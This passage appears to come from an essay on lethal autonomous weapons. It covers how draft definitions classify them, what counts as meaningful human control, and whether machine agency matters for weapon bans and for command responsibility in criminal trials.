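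Whether a weapon understands the value of a life mostly doesn't affect how it is classified. Like most official definitions, the December 2025 draft by the CCW GGE on LAWS depends on what a weapon can do, so an inspector could apply it without any view about minds.

A demand for human control doesn't depend on agency either. People want control over floods and fighting dogs, and armies want it over their own soldiers. The practical problem is to say how much control is enough. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot who sees other aircraft only as icons that an AI has labelled as friend or foe. She presses the button, but if the labels are wrong, her approval adds very little control. Sparrow also predicted in 2007 that armies would want to do without human approval because battles were getting faster and enemies could attack the radio links. The drones without antennas in Ukraine suggest he was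 right to worry about this.

Some arguments for new rules depend on what machines understand. If weapons that target people should be banned because no machine can understand the value of a human life, a machine that could understand it would weaken the case for the ban. A government might still want a human to decide whether to kill, either because it couldn't tell whether the machine's understanding was genuine or because it thought people should answer to one another for killing.

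Agency could also matter in criminal trials. Under *command responsibility*, a court can convict a commander who knew or should have known that his forces were committing crimes and failed to stop or punish them. The doctrine depends on a subordinate having committed a crime. If a weapon can't commit one, prosecutors can't easily use the doctrine against the officer who launched it, and may have to prove that he intended the deaths or that another law made him liable for the risk. Governments could avoid the problem with a rule that makes whoever launches an autonomous weapon legally responsible for what it attacks. Judges could apply that rule without deciding whether the weapon had chosen anything.
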